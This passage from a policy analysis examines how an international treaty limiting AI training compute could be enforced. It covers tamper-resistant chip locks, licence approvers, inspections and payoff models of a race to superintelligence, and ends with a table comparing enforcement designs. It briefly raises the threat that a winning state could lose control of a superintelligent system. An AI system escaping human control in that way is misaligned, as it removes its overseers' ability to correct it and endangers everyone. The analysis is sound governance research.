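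The hardest problem is that the accused state would have the chips in its own buildings. Unlike a criminal trying to break a lock, the US government could give thousands of chips to its weapons laboratories and let them work for years. Even if opening the case destroyed the chip, the government could sacrifice many while it looked for a method that worked. It might also refuse to install updates, or influence the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose sending about one finished device in a thousand for detailed examination. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

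A government that secretly broke the locks on its own chips could escape the penalty, then refuse to approve licences for other countries' chips and be the only one with working computers. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could make some rule-enforcing designs unacceptable to major states. Letting a majority of approvers extend existing licences would reduce the risk.

Inspectors could help by visiting locked chips to look for damage. Barnett suggests that if states lost trust in monitoring altogether, they could turn their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, though they would lose everything useful the chips were doing. But after a breach the United States could bar the inspectors, and the locks would then have to work without inspections.

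The locks would also not affect older chips that lack them, and a state could gradually leave the agreement by making new chips without locks. Neither country can quickly do this with leading-edge chips, because no single state has the whole supply chain. Even a lock that held for only a year would last longer than several large training runs.

Washington would have to accept that foreign governments could shut down computers that American banks, hospitals and perhaps armed forces relied on. Aarne and Petrie would exempt small clusters and let chips keep running models the approvers had already cleared as safe. With those exemptions, a shutdown would mostly affect new training, and a government could use it without causing a wider emergency. That would make the threat more believable and easier to accept in advance.

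### The case for little enforcement

Katzke and Futerman think that states which understood the danger would need hardly any of these penalties. They say a race to superintelligence would be disastrous for the states in it if the winner would dominate everyone else militarily, which is why some argue that the United States must race. A rival might attack to stop the project. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

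No sensible government would then want to race unless it thought the other side was racing. Katzke and Futerman give illustrative payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other side gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but that would contradict their text.) If p is the chance that the other side is holding back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better once p is above about 11%. With so much to lose, even patchy inspections could give both sides enough confidence to hold back. In the formula at the start of this section, B is negative, so there is nothing for a penalty to outweigh.

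Aarne and Petrie reach a similar result with less extreme numbers. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much to a government as the present balance of power, and that cheating first gives it a 75% chance of winning. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the present balance of power before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is above about 11%, cheating is worth less than the present balance of power.

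These results depend on what governments believe. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They take these assumptions from people who favour a race, without arguing for them, to show that the case for racing defeats itself. The argument is a strong reply to those people but has gaps as a guide to drafting.

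A run at four times the cap need not look like a bid for superintelligence. The officials who approved it in Texas may have expected a better coding assistant and a modest military advantage. If so, they would give B an ordinary positive value, and the usual reasons for penalties would apply. Governments also do not currently share the fear, as Kratsios made plain to the Security Council. Katzke and Futerman describe a well-informed government that still races because it sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds the system, but a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it does not.

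They also rely on enforcement, because they expect the fear of war to hold states back, and war is a penalty with a very high C. If both governments were that afraid, modest penalties and decent inspections would probably be enough. An agreement signed with less fear, perhaps after one alarming accident, would need stronger penalties, which the two governments would be less willing to accept.

### The designs applied to Texas

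The table assumes that the agency's inspectors have reported the Texas run and that the United States refuses to stop it. For the Inner Mongolia run, the roles are reversed, and American controls on chips and chipmaking tools replace Chinese controls on rare earths.

| Design | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Who acts | How fast | Can the United States stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
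| Reciprocal withdrawal | The agency, or Chinese intelligence | China | China | Days, though the INF dispute took five years | No |
| Coalition sanctions | The agency | Each government for itself | The governments that join | Days to announce, months or years to have much effect | No, but it can pressure allies to stay out |
| Rare-earth controls | The agency, if China waits for it | China | China | Weeks | No, but it can retaliate |
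| Draft treaty, Executive Council | Inspectors at declared sites; elsewhere, a challenge inspection by consensus | The United States and China together | The treaty's parties | About a week for the first exchanges, then no deadline | Yes |
| Draft treaty, Article XII | The state that acts, from its own evidence | The same state | The same state | Hours in an emergency | Not under the treaty, but the threat of retaliation probably would |
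| Chip licences, any one signature | The agency | All the approvers together | The locks, automatically | Never, while the United States keeps signing | Yes |
| Chip licences, three of five signatures | The agency | Any three approvers that refuse to sign | The locks, automatically | When the licence expires, within about a month | Not by voting, but perhaps by breaking the locks |
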